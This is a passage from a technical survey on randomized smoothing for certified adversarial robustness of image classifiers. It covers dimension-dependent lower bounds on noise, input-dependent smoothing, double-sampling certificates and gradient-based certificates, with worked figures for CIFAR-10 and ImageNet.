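Since changing the distance cannot help, the defender can only change the noise. Blum and colleagues proved a lower bound on the noise that holds for every smoothing distribution. They first showed that if a guarantee covers every classifier whose top label leads by more than δ, then the noise D satisfies TV(D, D + v) ≤ δ for every permitted shift v.

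To prove this, suppose some permitted shift has a TV above δ. Then the probability of some region S falls by more than δ under that shift. Blum and colleagues construct a randomized classifier with labels 0 and 1 whose probability of returning 1 is exactly ½ higher inside S than outside. They set its probabilities so that the vote is tied after the shift. Before the shift, the probability of S is more than δ higher, so label 1 gets more than ½ + δ/2 of the vote and leads by more than δ. The classifier therefore qualifies for the guarantee, yet the attack succeeds against it.

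Write η for a draw of the noise and ε for the certified ℓp radius, with p ≥ 2. The theorem then says that the mean squared length of the noise satisfies

E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε² d^(2−2/p) / 800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

The proof begins with noise on a line, where the total variation distance between the noise and a copy shifted by ε is at most δ. It divides the line into intervals of length ε, so that the shift moves each interval onto the next. Between any two intervals, the increases in probability from one interval to the next add up to at most δ, because their sum is the change that the shift makes to the probability of a single event, a union of intervals. The probability of an interval approaches zero far from the origin, so no interval can have probability greater than δ.

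Noise that puts probability at most δ in each interval must occupy at least 1/δ intervals, so it must spread over a length of about ε/δ. This argument is strong when δ is small. For larger δ, Blum and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean when the variance is small. Together, the two arguments show that the mean square of the noise is at least (ε²/200)(1 − δ)/δ².

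In d dimensions, the one-dimensional result applies to the component of the noise along any permitted shift v, with ‖v‖₂ in place of ε. This is because the shift moves that component by ‖v‖₂, and ignoring the other directions cannot increase the TV. The noise has to be widest along the shifts with the greatest Euclidean length, which for p above 2 point towards the corners of a cube.

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Replacing each vector u in a perpendicular set with the pair (u, u) and (u, −u) gives a perpendicular set in twice as many dimensions. When d is a power of two, repeating this step gives d perpendicular vectors with entries of ±1, which point to corners of a d-dimensional cube. For other values of d, the proof uses the largest power of two b that does not exceed d, which is always more than d/2, and sets the remaining coordinates to zero. Scaled to ℓp size ε,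 each vector has Euclidean length ε·b^(1/2−1/p).

To complete the proof, we use Pythagoras's theorem, by which the squared length of η is at least the sum of its squared components along these b directions. Each component has a mean square of at least (ε² b^(1−2/p)/200)(1 − δ)/δ². Summing over the b directions changes the factor b^(1−2/p) to b^(2−2/p), and replacing b with d/2 changes the constant from 200 to 800.

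Dividing by d gives the mean squared noise per coordinate, which must be at least (ε² d^(1−2/p)/800)(1 − δ)/δ². At p = 2 the exponent of d is zero, so constant noise per coordinate may be enough. At p = ∞ the exponent is 1, so the root-mean-square noise per coordinate has to grow at least as fast as √d.

A defender cannot satisfy this average by putting very large noise into a few coordinates and almost none into the rest. If the coordinate with the largest variance is removed, the noise in the remaining coordinates must still hide every permitted shift in them, so the theorem applies again and at least one of them must also have a large variance. Blum and colleagues repeat this step until only 1% of the coordinates remain. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the required variance is then 100 times smaller, so the required standard deviation is only 10 times smaller, and 99% of the coordinates must have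 at least that much noise.

Gaussian noise achieves the same rate. Blum and colleagues show that σ = 4.5(ε/δ)d^(1/2−1/p) keeps the TV distance below δ for every shift of ℓp size ε. They conclude that, against ℓ∞ attacks, smoothing can do little better than a Gaussian ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

They also describe independent noise that meets the requirement as heavy-tailed, meaning very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. This is misleading for an image of a given size, since Gaussian noise with a large enough σ meets the requirement and has light tails. Their tail inequality only has to hold at some point, not every point. The description is right only if the same distribution has to work in every dimension.

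### The noise floor for real image sizes

The standard attack of 8 intensity levels has an ε of 8/255. If the guarantee must cover every classifier with a lead above 0.5, the theorem requires root-mean-square noise of at least ε√d/20 per colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.09 for a 32 by 32 image, 0.61 for 224 by 224 and 2.8 for 1,024 by 1,024.

The table compares this floor with the σ that Gaussian noise needs for the same guarantee when there are two classes. In that case, a lead of 0.5 corresponds to p_A = 0.75, and a lead of 0.98 to p_A = 0.99.

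| Image side | d | Floor, lead 0.5 | Gaussian σ, lead 0.5 | Floor, lead 0.98 | Gaussian σ, lead 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 0.61 | 18 | 0.06 | 5.2 |
| 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 2.8 | 82 | 0.28 | 24 |

All four noise columns grow as √d, but the theorem's floor is about 30 times lower than the Gaussian requirement at a lead of 0.5 and more than 80 times lower at 0.98. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and the factor (1 − δ)/δ² goes to zero as the required lead approaches 1. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that the required noise grows as √d, but weak evidence of how much noise is needed. The theorem alone would allow a 224 by 224 image to be certified with noise of 0.06, which existing classifiers handle easily, if the base classifier were almost always right and someone found noise close to the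 floor.

Blum and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.12 and TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an input and on an attacked copy of it. After dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d, they certified 62.6% of test images against ℓ∞ changes of 2 intensity levels. The best earlier smoothing result in their comparison was 60.8%, and the methods without smoothing reached 45.9% to 54.0%. The √d penalty was evidently tolerable at this image size and radius. However, the required ℓ2 radius was 0.435, or 3.6σ, so certification already needed a p_A of about 0.9998.

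In another experiment, Blum and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, which kept σ/√d constant. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes, which they read as support for their theorem. This support is weak because they calculated each radius with the Gaussian formula and divided it by √d, so the dependence on σ/√d was built in. The experiment does suggest that enlarged copies of small images tolerate proportionally more noise, but that is a separate finding, and it favours the defender.

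### Independent noise in every coordinate

Much sharper bounds are available for a narrower class of noise, whose coordinates are independent draws from one distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that for this class, when p is above 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius decreases as 1/d^(1/2−1/p), the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

Suppose there are two classes and the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric about zero and has standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the base classifier depends only on the average of all the coordinates, measured from its value at x, and returns the winning label when this average is below a threshold t. Independent noise partly cancels, so the average has standard deviation σ/√d. By Chebyshev's inequality and symmetry, the average exceeds t with probability at most σ²/(2dt²). If t is chosen so that this probability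 equals 1 − p_A, then t ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

An attacker who raises every coordinate by t moves the middle of the distribution to the threshold and ties the vote. This perturbation has ℓp size t·d^(1/p), so no certificate based on p_A can exceed

σ / (√(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/2−1/p)).

At p_A = 0.99 the bound is 7.07σ/d^(1/2−1/p), and Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/d^(1/2−1/p). No other independent, symmetric noise of the same variance can therefore certify a radius more than about three times as large. For the 224 by 224 image and the standard attack, such noise needs a σ of at least 1.7, while Gaussian noise needs 5.2. Noise of this kind cannot attain the general theorem's lower bound on σ, which is 0.06.

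The true gap is probably even smaller. By the central limit theorem, an average of thousands of independent draws from a fixed distribution with finite variance is close to Gaussian. The threshold t is then about 2.33σ/√d at p_A = 0.99, and the bound falls to roughly the Gaussian radius. Escaping this argument would require noise with rare, extremely large values or dependent coordinates.

Kumar and colleagues prove a closely matching result for generalised Gaussian noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|z|^q) for some q. Within that family, ordinary Gaussian noise is best for p ≥ 2, up to a constant factor. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. For noise spread evenly over a region of fixed size, their rates are worse, at 1/d^(1−1/p) for a cube and 1/d for an ℓ1 ball, in line with the shrinking overlaps of such regions.

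Jamie Hayes reached a similar conclusion in 2020 for location-scale distributions, a class that includes generalised Gaussians, but his use of KL makes the bound loose. A limit on KL-based certificates also would not by itself limit the Neyman–Pearson certificate, which can prove more.

### Why the limit begins above p = 2

The averaging argument does not restrict the defender when p is below 2, because the exponent 1/2 − 1/p is then negative and the bound grows with d. Yang and colleagues explain the boundary at p = 2 more generally using cotype, a concept from the geometry of normed spaces.

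Cotype describes how the length of a sum grows when one adds vectors with random signs. If one takes a step of size ε along each of the d coordinate axes, with random signs, the sum has ℓ∞ length ε, because no coordinate changes by more than that, but ℓ2 length ε√d. Differences between probability distributions, measured by TV, grow in such random sums by at least a factor of order √d. To keep the TV difference small for every combined step of ℓ∞ size ε, the noise must therefore make the difference for each single step about √d times smaller, which generally requires noise of order ε√d in each coordinate. Against ℓ2 attacks, the combined step is √d times as long as a single step, so the defender doesn't need the extra noise.

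This argument is rough, but it leads to the rate that Yang and colleagues prove. A method that uses only the label probabilities under noise cannot certify nontrivial accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)). For p up to 2, the minimum is 1, so the limit does not shrink as the dimension d grows. For p = ∞, the minimum is 1/√d.

Their positive results agree with this. They show that the best noise for a given attack norm has level sets (surfaces of equal density) in the shape of a Wulff crystal, which for ℓ1 attacks is a cube. Cube noise gave them the best certified ℓ1 accuracy of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its ℓ1 radius does not shrink with dimension. So the choice of noise can make a large difference, and cube noise performs poorly against ℓ2 attacks because it is matched to a different norm. Matching the noise to an ℓ∞ attack can improve the constant, but the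 factor of √d remains.

### What the ℓ2 bound of 5/√d means

If the limit begins above p = 2, then ℓ2 certificates should be free of it. In *Completing the Picture* (2021), however, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues present an upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius with 1/√d in it. The bound covers any smoothing distribution q that is continuous and symmetric about the origin, which includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform cube noise. It reads

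R < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p_A / (1 − 5×10⁻⁷); q),

where Ψ(r; q) is the probability that the noise is no longer than r. The last factor is thus the radius of a ball around the origin that contains slightly more than a share p_A of the noise.

Like the other bounds, this one comes from a bad classifier. A flat plane about 5ρ/√d from the centre of that ball, which has radius ρ, cuts off a cap, and the classifier returns the winning label in the rest of the ball. In high dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one, so for a suitably chosen plane the cap contains less than a millionth of the noise, which the small correction in the formula allows for. A shift of 5ρ/√d puts the centre of the noise on the plane, and by symmetry at most half of the noise is then on the winning side.

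This bound hardly falls as d grows, because its last factor, the radius of the ball, grows roughly in proportion to √d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* quotes the bound and concludes that the ℓ2 radius diminishes with d, without accounting for this growth. Gaussian noise typically has length σ√d, because its squared length is the sum of d terms that average σ². In high dimensions nearly all draws are close to this length, with a spread of only about 0.7σ. At p_A = 0.99 the ball has a radius of about 57σ for the 32 by 32 image and 390σ for the 224 by 224 one. Multiplying by 5/√d gives bounds of 5.15σ and 5.02σ, both about twice the true Gaussian radius of 2.33σ.

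So the factor 1/√d relates the certified radius to the total length of the noise. If the total length stays fixed as d grows, as with uniform noise in a Euclidean ball of fixed size, the noise in each coordinate shrinks and so does the radius. Wu and colleagues let σ fall as d rises in their Gaussian comparison. The abstract of *Completing the Picture* correctly describes a constant multiplier of order 1/√d, but the poster's summary, that the radius itself scales as 1/√d, holds only for noise of fixed total length.

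The theorem shows that no symmetric noise of nearly constant length can certify an ℓ2 radius much above five times its root-mean-square level per coordinate. Gaussian noise already certifies almost half that radius at p_A = 0.99, so other noise has little room to improve on it. For cube noise of half-width λ, the bound is about 2.9λ in any dimension. This is far above the true radius, which falls as 1/√d because of the cube's shape.

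In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report a result that fits the same reading. They study noise that is the same in every direction but has a different exponent in its density from the Gaussian. They derive a formula for its certified radius and find that it converges to the standard Gaussian formula as d increases. When nearly all noise vectors have about the same length, changing how the density falls off with distance has little effect on the radius.

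Wu and colleagues also extend their bound to p above 2 for noise that is the same in every direction, where the multiplier becomes 5/d^(1−1/p). For Gaussian noise of length σ√d, the bound is 5σ/d^(1/2−1/p), or 5σ/√d against ℓ∞ attacks. It still shrinks as the dimension grows, even with the noise per coordinate fixed, and at the same rate as the bounds of Kumar, Blum and Yang and their colleagues. On real data, *Completing the Picture* reports only a small gap between the certified radii and the bounds.

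### Noise that changes from one input to another

All of these bounds assume that the noise has the same distribution at every input. Defenders have reason to vary it, because a small σ preserves accuracy near a decision boundary, while a large σ allows a larger radius for an input far from any boundary. However, if σ depends on the input, the attacker's shift can change both the centre of the noise and its width.

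Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that varying the noise width between inputs is a serious problem in high dimensions. Let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of the noise at the original and attacked inputs. The worst region is a half-space when the two are equal, as in the ordinary Gaussian proof, but it becomes a ball or everything outside a ball when they differ, because the most informative feature of a noisy sample is then its distance from a point.

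The two distributions can be easy to distinguish even when they have the same centre. For a 32 by 32 colour image, noise with standard deviation σ₀ has a length of about 55.4σ₀. If σ₁ is 5% smaller, the typical length is 52.7σ₀. The gap is about four times the spread of the lengths, so the length of a noise sample is nearly always enough to identify its distribution. For a 224 by 224 image, the same 5% difference gives a gap of about 27 times the spread. A worst-case classifier can assign labels by this length, and then no attacked input with that σ₁ can be certified, however close it is to the original.

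Súkeník and colleagues give a precise condition for the case where σ₁ is smaller. With N input coordinates, certification is impossible if

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2·log(1 − p_A)/N.

At p_A = 0.99, σ₁ must be at least 92.4% of σ₀ for MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale digits. The minimum is 96.1% for CIFAR-10 and 99.5% for ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. The permitted difference shrinks roughly as 1/√N. These limits apply at zero distance. If an attack also moves the centre, σ₁ must be even closer to σ₀.

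They conclude that several earlier methods, which chose σ separately for each test image, had no valid guarantee. Their own method increases σ with the average distance from an input to its 20 nearest training images, but by only about 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by certifying images beyond the usual cut-off, but generally did worse at larger σ. The differences in ordinary accuracy were not statistically significant, and numerical problems kept them from using the method on ImageNet.

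In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev published a way around this restriction in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which is unrelated to the similarly named 2024 method. They let σ take only a few values and require it to be constant in a ball around each input. Within that ball the attacker cannot change the width of the noise, so the standard Gaussian certificate applies. The certified radius is the smaller of the Gaussian radius and the radius within which σ is known to be constant.

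To establish that σ is constant, they use smoothing a second time. One smoothed classifier chooses σ for an input and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. Another then labels the input using that σ. Each certificate uses half of the permitted error probability. Inputs near a boundary where the chosen σ changes receive only a small radius, but σ can differ by any amount between distant inputs.

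This flexibility seems to come from the requirement that σ be locally constant. Sun and colleagues instead attribute it to their proof, which uses Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change, in place of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But both proofs give the same radius for a fixed σ, and the obstacle that Súkeník and colleagues found arises only when σ₀ and σ₁ differ. Their theorem still holds, but it does not apply to any pair of inputs that the new certificate compares.

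Sun and colleagues report that their method improves certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains were 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, they were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The method gives each image a more suitable σ, but both of its certificates are ordinary Gaussian ℓ2 certificates, so an ℓ∞ guarantee derived from them still loses a factor of √d.

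## The case that the limit comes from too little information about the classifier

Each bound in the previous section comes from a classifier designed to be as bad as its p_A allows. A trained network may behave much better, but a proof that starts from p_A alone has to cover the worst case. On this second view, the factor of √d arises because the certificate uses too little information about f. A defender who learned more about f could then certify a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier.

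Kou and colleagues make this objection to the earlier hardness results, but it applies equally to their own certificate, which also depends on f only through p_A.

### Probing the classifier with more kinds of noise

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* separates smoothing the classifier f from gathering information about it, which usually rely on the same noise distribution. The smoothing noise defines the vote, so it is part of the deployed classifier. Sampling f under other noise distributions at certification time gives more information without changing the vote, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Each distribution provides another probability that f returns the winning label, and the certificate takes the worst case over all classifiers that match every probability. Adding a distribution can only remove classifiers from that set, so it never makes the certificate worse.

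The main example uses uniform noise in a Euclidean ball of radius r and a classifier that errs only inside a cone with its tip at x. As the cone narrows, the winning label's true share of the vote approaches 1, even after a shift. The ordinary certificate still assumes that the classifier errs everywhere in the shifted ball that lies outside the original one. For a shift of r/10 in 3,072 dimensions, it guarantees a share of only 0.006. The gap between the true and guaranteed shares tends to 1 as the dimension d grows.

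Part of that growth comes from holding r fixed, as in the earlier examples of noise in a ball. If the standard deviation per coordinate stays at s instead, the gap for a shift of length s is about 0.38 whenever the dimension is high.

The same work tests whether the ordinary certificate has slack on real networks. It argues that wherever this certificate is already the best possible, p_A must fall as the noise ball widens. In its test on three CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise, widening the ball by 0.05 raised p_A for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The conclusion that the certificate has slack for all these images does not strictly follow. A classifier can attain the worst case by erring only where the noise lands after one particular shift, and be right everywhere else. Wider noise rarely lands there, so p_A, which averages over all directions, can rise even though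 the certificate has no slack against an attack in that one direction.

In principle, using enough noise distributions closes the gap completely. For smoothing noise that is uniform in a cube, the proof divides the surrounding space into a grid of small cells and evaluates f under noise confined to each cell. A cell counts as safe if f returns the winning label there with probability 1, and every other cell counts as an error. As the cells shrink, the provable share of the vote approaches the true share.

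The number of noises needed grows exponentially with d. With only two cells per coordinate, a 32 by 32 colour image needs 2^3072 noises, a number with 925 digits.

Prior knowledge about the decision boundary can greatly reduce this. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at x, two concentric noises determine its angle and the certificate becomes exact. The paper suggests that a few noises might also be enough for networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, but it does not prove this. It also does not implement its certificates, because finding the worst-case region for several noises at once is still a hard optimisation problem.

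### Double sampling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, built a working certificate from one extra noise. Their method, DSRS for short, uses a smoothing distribution P and a second distribution Q, which in the main version is P with every draw longer than some distance T removed. It has four steps:

1. Sample f under P to estimate p_A.
2. Sample f under Q to estimate q_A, the probability of the winning label under the second noise.
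3. For a candidate shift δ, find the lowest share of the vote that the winning label can have at x + δ among all classifiers with this p_A and this q_A.
4. If that share is above one half, try a longer shift, and otherwise a shorter one.

The third step is a minimisation with two constraints, which the ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma cannot handle. Li and colleagues pass to the dual, where each constraint has a multiplier. The worst region then consists of the points z where

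p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z),

with p and q the densities of P and Q. If λ₂ is zero, this is the ordinary Neyman–Pearson region. Because Q is a truncated copy of P, q is proportional to p inside the ball of radius T and zero outside it. The rule therefore amounts to two cut-offs on the usual density ratio, one inside the ball and one outside. The value of q_A fixes the inner cut-off, and p_A then fixes the outer one.

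Both noise distributions are the same in every direction, so all the probabilities can be computed with one-dimensional integrals. Li and colleagues prove that the dual has the same solution as the original problem, so the method finds the largest radius that p_A and q_A allow. Because sampling gives only an interval for each probability, the method uses the least favourable pair of values in those intervals. This calculation takes about 3 seconds per ImageNet image, while the sampling takes about 200 seconds.

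### How the radius can grow with √d

The theorem about dimension needs an assumption about f and an unusual smoothing noise. For the assumption, take ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let T be the distance within which a share P_con of its draws fall. The base classifier satisfies (σ, P_con)-concentration at x if

Pr[f(x + ε) = y, given ‖ε‖₂ ≤ T] = 1,

where y is the true label. In other words, f is right everywhere within distance T of x, except perhaps on a set of zero volume. For P_con = 0.5, T is almost exactly σ√d.

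The smoothing noise is a generalised Gaussian with density proportional to

‖ε‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖ε‖₂²/(2σ′²)),

where σ′ keeps the mean squared length at σ²d. If k is close to d/2, the lengths of the draws vary widely, while ordinary Gaussian draws nearly all have length close to σ√d.

Li and colleagues prove that if f satisfies concentration and k is at most 15 below d/2, DSRS certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for any image size, or about 2.5 intensity levels when σ = 0.5. When P_con = 0.5, the steps of the proof hold for d above 40,000, so they cover a 224 by 224 image but not a 32 by 32 one.

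To see where the √d comes from, suppose f is right within σ√d of x and wrong everywhere else, and set k = d/2 − 4, as Li and colleagues do for ImageNet. A shift of length r is almost perpendicular to nearly every noise vector, so it adds about r² to the squared distance from x. The noise has a mean squared length of σ²d, but its lengths vary so much that the median squared length is only 0.918σ²d. At least half of the noisy samples therefore stay within σ√d of x until r² reaches 0.082σ²d, which gives a radius of 0.286σ√d, or 111σ for a 224 by 224 image.

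In this example p_A is only 0.57. A half-space with the same p_A has its boundary 0.15σ from x, so a certificate based on p_A alone cannot exceed 0.15σ. Knowing q_A as well raises the provable radius to 111σ.

With ordinary Gaussian noise, extra information helps less. Li and colleagues prove that for a ball-shaped classifier like this one, no certification method can reach a radius of c√d for any constant c above zero once d is large, because the smoothed classifier itself changes its answer at a shorter distance. If the ball is just large enough for a p_A of 0.99, the true radius is about 1.8σd^(1/4), or 13.5σ for the 32 by 32 image and 36σ for the 224 by 224 one. That is far above the usual 2.33σ, but the corresponding ℓ∞ radius still falls as d^(−1/4). Removing the curse of dimensionality altogether requires both the extra information and a different noise distribution.

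### Which classifiers satisfy the assumption

Unlike the ball-shaped classifier, a linear classifier does not satisfy concentration. If its boundary lies 2.33σ from x, p_A is 0.99 under Gaussian noise, but about 1% of the draws inside the ball of radius σ√d land on the wrong side. The true radius is 2.33σ in any number of dimensions, and no additional information about the classifier can enlarge it.

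The assumption is strong, because at P_con = 0.5 it requires f to be right almost everywhere within σ√d, which is fifty times the radius the theorem guarantees.

The assumption also conflicts with accuracy on other images. With σ = 0.5 and colour values from 0 to 1, the ball contains every image whose root-mean-square difference from x is below 0.5 per colour value. Even two images of random colour values differ by only about 0.41. If the ball contains an image of another class, and f correctly labels that image and a small neighbourhood around it, then f violates the assumption at x.

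Such a neighbourhood takes up a vanishing share of the ball, so the assumption could still hold approximately. Li and colleagues tested this on 89 ImageNet pictures that a network trained with σ = 0.5 classified correctly without noise. They drew 1,000 random points at each of several distances from each picture and counted how many the network labelled correctly. For most pictures, nearly all the labels were correct up to some distance and nearly all were wrong beyond it, much as they would be if the correctly classified region were a ball.

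A test of this kind is unlikely to detect a rare bad direction. A flat boundary 5σ from x cuts off about 3 in 10 million points on the sphere of radius σ√d, so 1,000 random points would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who moves x 5σ straight towards the boundary makes the vote a tie.

### Why sampling cannot supply the missing information

The same difficulty limits any certificate computed from f's labels on random draws. Suppose all N draws of Gaussian noise receive the right label, and a second classifier matches f except that it errs everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance r in some direction. If all N draws would probably miss that region, the method will certify the second classifier just as it did f, although the second can fail at distance r. To keep the error rate at 0.001 with N = 100,000, the method cannot certify more than about 3.8σ, whatever it calculates from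 the labels. Sampling puts the same ceiling on the ordinary Gaussian certificate, and this ceiling does not depend on d.

The generalised Gaussian has heavier tails, so its draws reach distant boundaries more often. In the ImageNet setting, this raises the ceiling to about 4.5σ. The guaranteed radius of 0.02σ√d is 7.8σ for a 224 by 224 image. Establishing it would take about 140 million draws, or more than three days per image at the speed Li and colleagues report. No feasible number of draws could establish the 111σ of the ball example.

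The simulations show the same effect. Once they account for sampling error, the growth with dimension quickly flattens, although DSRS still certifies more than Neyman–Pearson and the gap widens with more samples.

They also simulate a weaker assumption, that f may err inside the ball with a probability that shrinks as exp(−d^α). (They describe this as the probability that the label is right, but their curves only fit if it is the probability that the label is wrong.) The radius then grows roughly as d^(α/1.18). At α = 0.5 this is close to √d, but for a 224 by 224 image the probability of error would have to be below 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

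The second view is right that p_A discards useful information, but sampled labels cannot provide enough of it to restore the √d. A bound on how fast the base classifier's output can change, such as the one Delattre and colleagues use, avoids this limit because it holds at every point, not only the sampled ones.

### The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues compared DSRS with the Neyman–Pearson certificate on 1,000 test images from each dataset. Both methods used the same generalised Gaussian smoothing and 100,000 draws per image, which DSRS split equally between P and Q. On CIFAR-10 they used a second noise with a different variance because they found it worked better than a truncated one. The table gives the percentage of images each method certified at three ℓ2 radii, with the Neyman–Pearson figure first. Consistency training encourages a network to give the same answer under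 different draws of noise.

| Dataset and training | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 18.9 → 20.6 | 4.1 → 6.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 32.3 → 35.2 | 13.8 → 15.3 | 5.1 → 6.5 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 33.2 → 35.3 | 13.7 → 18.7 | 3.6 → 5.7 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 36.8 → 39.3 | 19.1 → 22.6 | 8.5 → 10.4 |

DSRS also certified the same share of images at a larger radius. On ImageNet with noisy-image training, it certified 18.7% of images at a radius of 2.0, while Neyman–Pearson certified that share only up to a radius of about 1.68, so the DSRS radius is about 19% larger. The same calculation gives an increase of about 17% for consistency training on ImageNet and 8% to 9% for the two CIFAR-10 models.

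If the radius grew in proportion to √d, it would increase sevenfold between these two image sizes. DSRS's advantage increases on the larger images, as the theory predicts, but only from under a tenth to under a fifth. Some of that increase may come from differences between the datasets and between the second noises. A radius of 2.0 on ImageNet still covers only 1.3 intensity levels in ℓ∞ terms.

Li and colleagues obtained a larger gain, roughly doubling the radius, for an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and then smoothed with the generalised kind. Training with the generalised noise improved the Neyman–Pearson results but made the region of correct labels less ball-like, so DSRS improved on those results by less. They conclude that training methods designed for DSRS might do better. They acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing, with strong training and the Neyman–Pearson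 certificate, gave certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of DSRS.

A reproduction study supports this last comparison. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, reran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times with the original code. They report that their CIFAR-10 results came within 1.7% of the published ones. This is true of most of their table, but one entry is 60.5% where the original has 64.7%. Overall, DSRS again certified more images than Neyman–Pearson under generalised Gaussian noise.

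Under ordinary Gaussian noise, DSRS did no better than Neyman–Pearson and often slightly worse, since it uses half of its samples on the second distribution. Gupta and colleagues calculated the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 for nine combinations of training methods at σ = 0.5. In all nine, ordinary Gaussian noise with Neyman–Pearson gave a larger average than generalised noise with DSRS, by 8% to 12%. They lacked the computing power for ImageNet, so their study does not test whether the advantage of DSRS grows with dimension. They rely on a figure from the original work for that claim.

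Shu and colleagues improved DSRS by replacing the square in the exponent of the generalised Gaussian noise density with an adjustable power η. A smaller η gives a better constant in the √d bound when concentration holds, but a larger η certifies more when it does not hold well. On ImageNet, the best η raised certified accuracy by up to 6.4 percentage points over the original DSRS.

That improvement is larger than most in the table, but it is a maximum, not an average. The reversal in the best η also provides a rough check on the assumption. If larger values of η keep performing best on real networks, the √d theorem probably doesn't apply to those networks. Shu and colleagues also say that real classifiers may not satisfy concentration well.

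### Gradients of the smoothed score

Higher-order certificates use additional information about the classifier: the rate at which the winning label's share of the vote changes as x moves. For Gaussian noise, this gradient is the average of f(x + ε)·ε/σ², where f is 1 for the winning label and 0 otherwise. Estimating it requires only the noise vectors and the resulting labels, not access to the network's internals.

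Among classifiers with the same p_A, a half-space has the steepest gradient. If the measured gradient is shallower, f is not a half-space and the certificate can improve. A gradient of zero is the most favourable case because it rules out every classifier with errors on only one side of x, though it still allows a slab, a classifier that is correct only between two parallel planes at equal distances from x.

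At p_A = 0.99, each plane of the slab cuts off 0.5% of the noise and lies 2.58σ from x. The certificate therefore cannot exceed 2.58σ, which is 11% more than the limit of 2.33σ without the gradient. At p_A = 0.6, the gradient raises the limit from 0.25σ to 0.68σ, so it helps far more when the vote is close. These limits do not depend on d, so an ℓ∞ guarantee derived from them still shrinks as 1/√d.

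Estimating the gradient also takes many samples in high dimension because it has d components, each with its own sampling error. At p_A = 0.99, the gradient's length is at most 0.027/σ. With 100,000 draws for a 224 by 224 image, the errors in the components add up to a length of about 1.2/σ, roughly 45 times that maximum. Averaging over the losing labels instead gives the same gradient with its sign reversed and reduces the error to about 0.12/σ, still more than four times the gradient's length. To keep the total error constant, the number of draws has to grow in proportion to d. A defender who needs only the gradient's length can take the dot product of two independent estimates, which reduces the growth to √d.

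Li and colleagues describe the practical improvement from gradient certificates as relatively marginal, which fits these ceilings. As *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* notes, Mohapatra and colleagues showed in 2020 that the complete set of derivatives at x determines the smoothed classifier, but even the first derivatives take an extreme amount of computation.

### A measurement that would separate the two views

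The views differ on how far a smoothed network's true radius exceeds the radius that can be proved from p_A, and whether that gap widens with d. Li and colleagues compared p_A for 1,000 images each from ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which consists of shrunken ImageNet images, using networks trained with σ = 0.5. The two distributions of p_A were very similar. The ordinary ℓ2 certificate therefore stays about the same as image size increases, but the true radius remains unknown.

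Attacks on the smoothed classifier would help fill that gap. The experiment would use the same images at several resolutions, keep σ fixed, and search at each resolution for the shortest perturbation that changes the vote. If attacks succeeded at a small multiple of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) at every resolution, the networks would be nearly as fragile as their p_A allows, and no amount of information about them could restore a constant ℓ∞ radius. If the length of the shortest successful attack grew in proportion to √d, the networks would be more robust than their certificates show.

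The second result would be less conclusive than the first, because a better attack might still find a shorter perturbation. Confirming it would require a certificate whose ℓ2 radius grew with resolution on the same images. Because of the sampling ceiling, that certificate would need information from a source other than noisy labels.

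## The case for measuring perturbations in another space

An ℓ∞ guarantee loses a factor of √d, which is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image but only 1.7 for an input of three numbers. On the third view, the dimension that matters is therefore that of the space where the defender adds noise and measures perturbations, and the defender can choose this space.

One can describe an altered photograph by the light that moved between neighbouring pixels, by a change in colour balance, or by its projection onto a few patterns. Some alterations that are large when measured pixel by pixel become small in one of these descriptions, while others become large or can't be represented in it. A certificate in the new space covers a different set of attacks, so a larger radius there doesn't by itself mean more protection.

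### Images as distributions of mass

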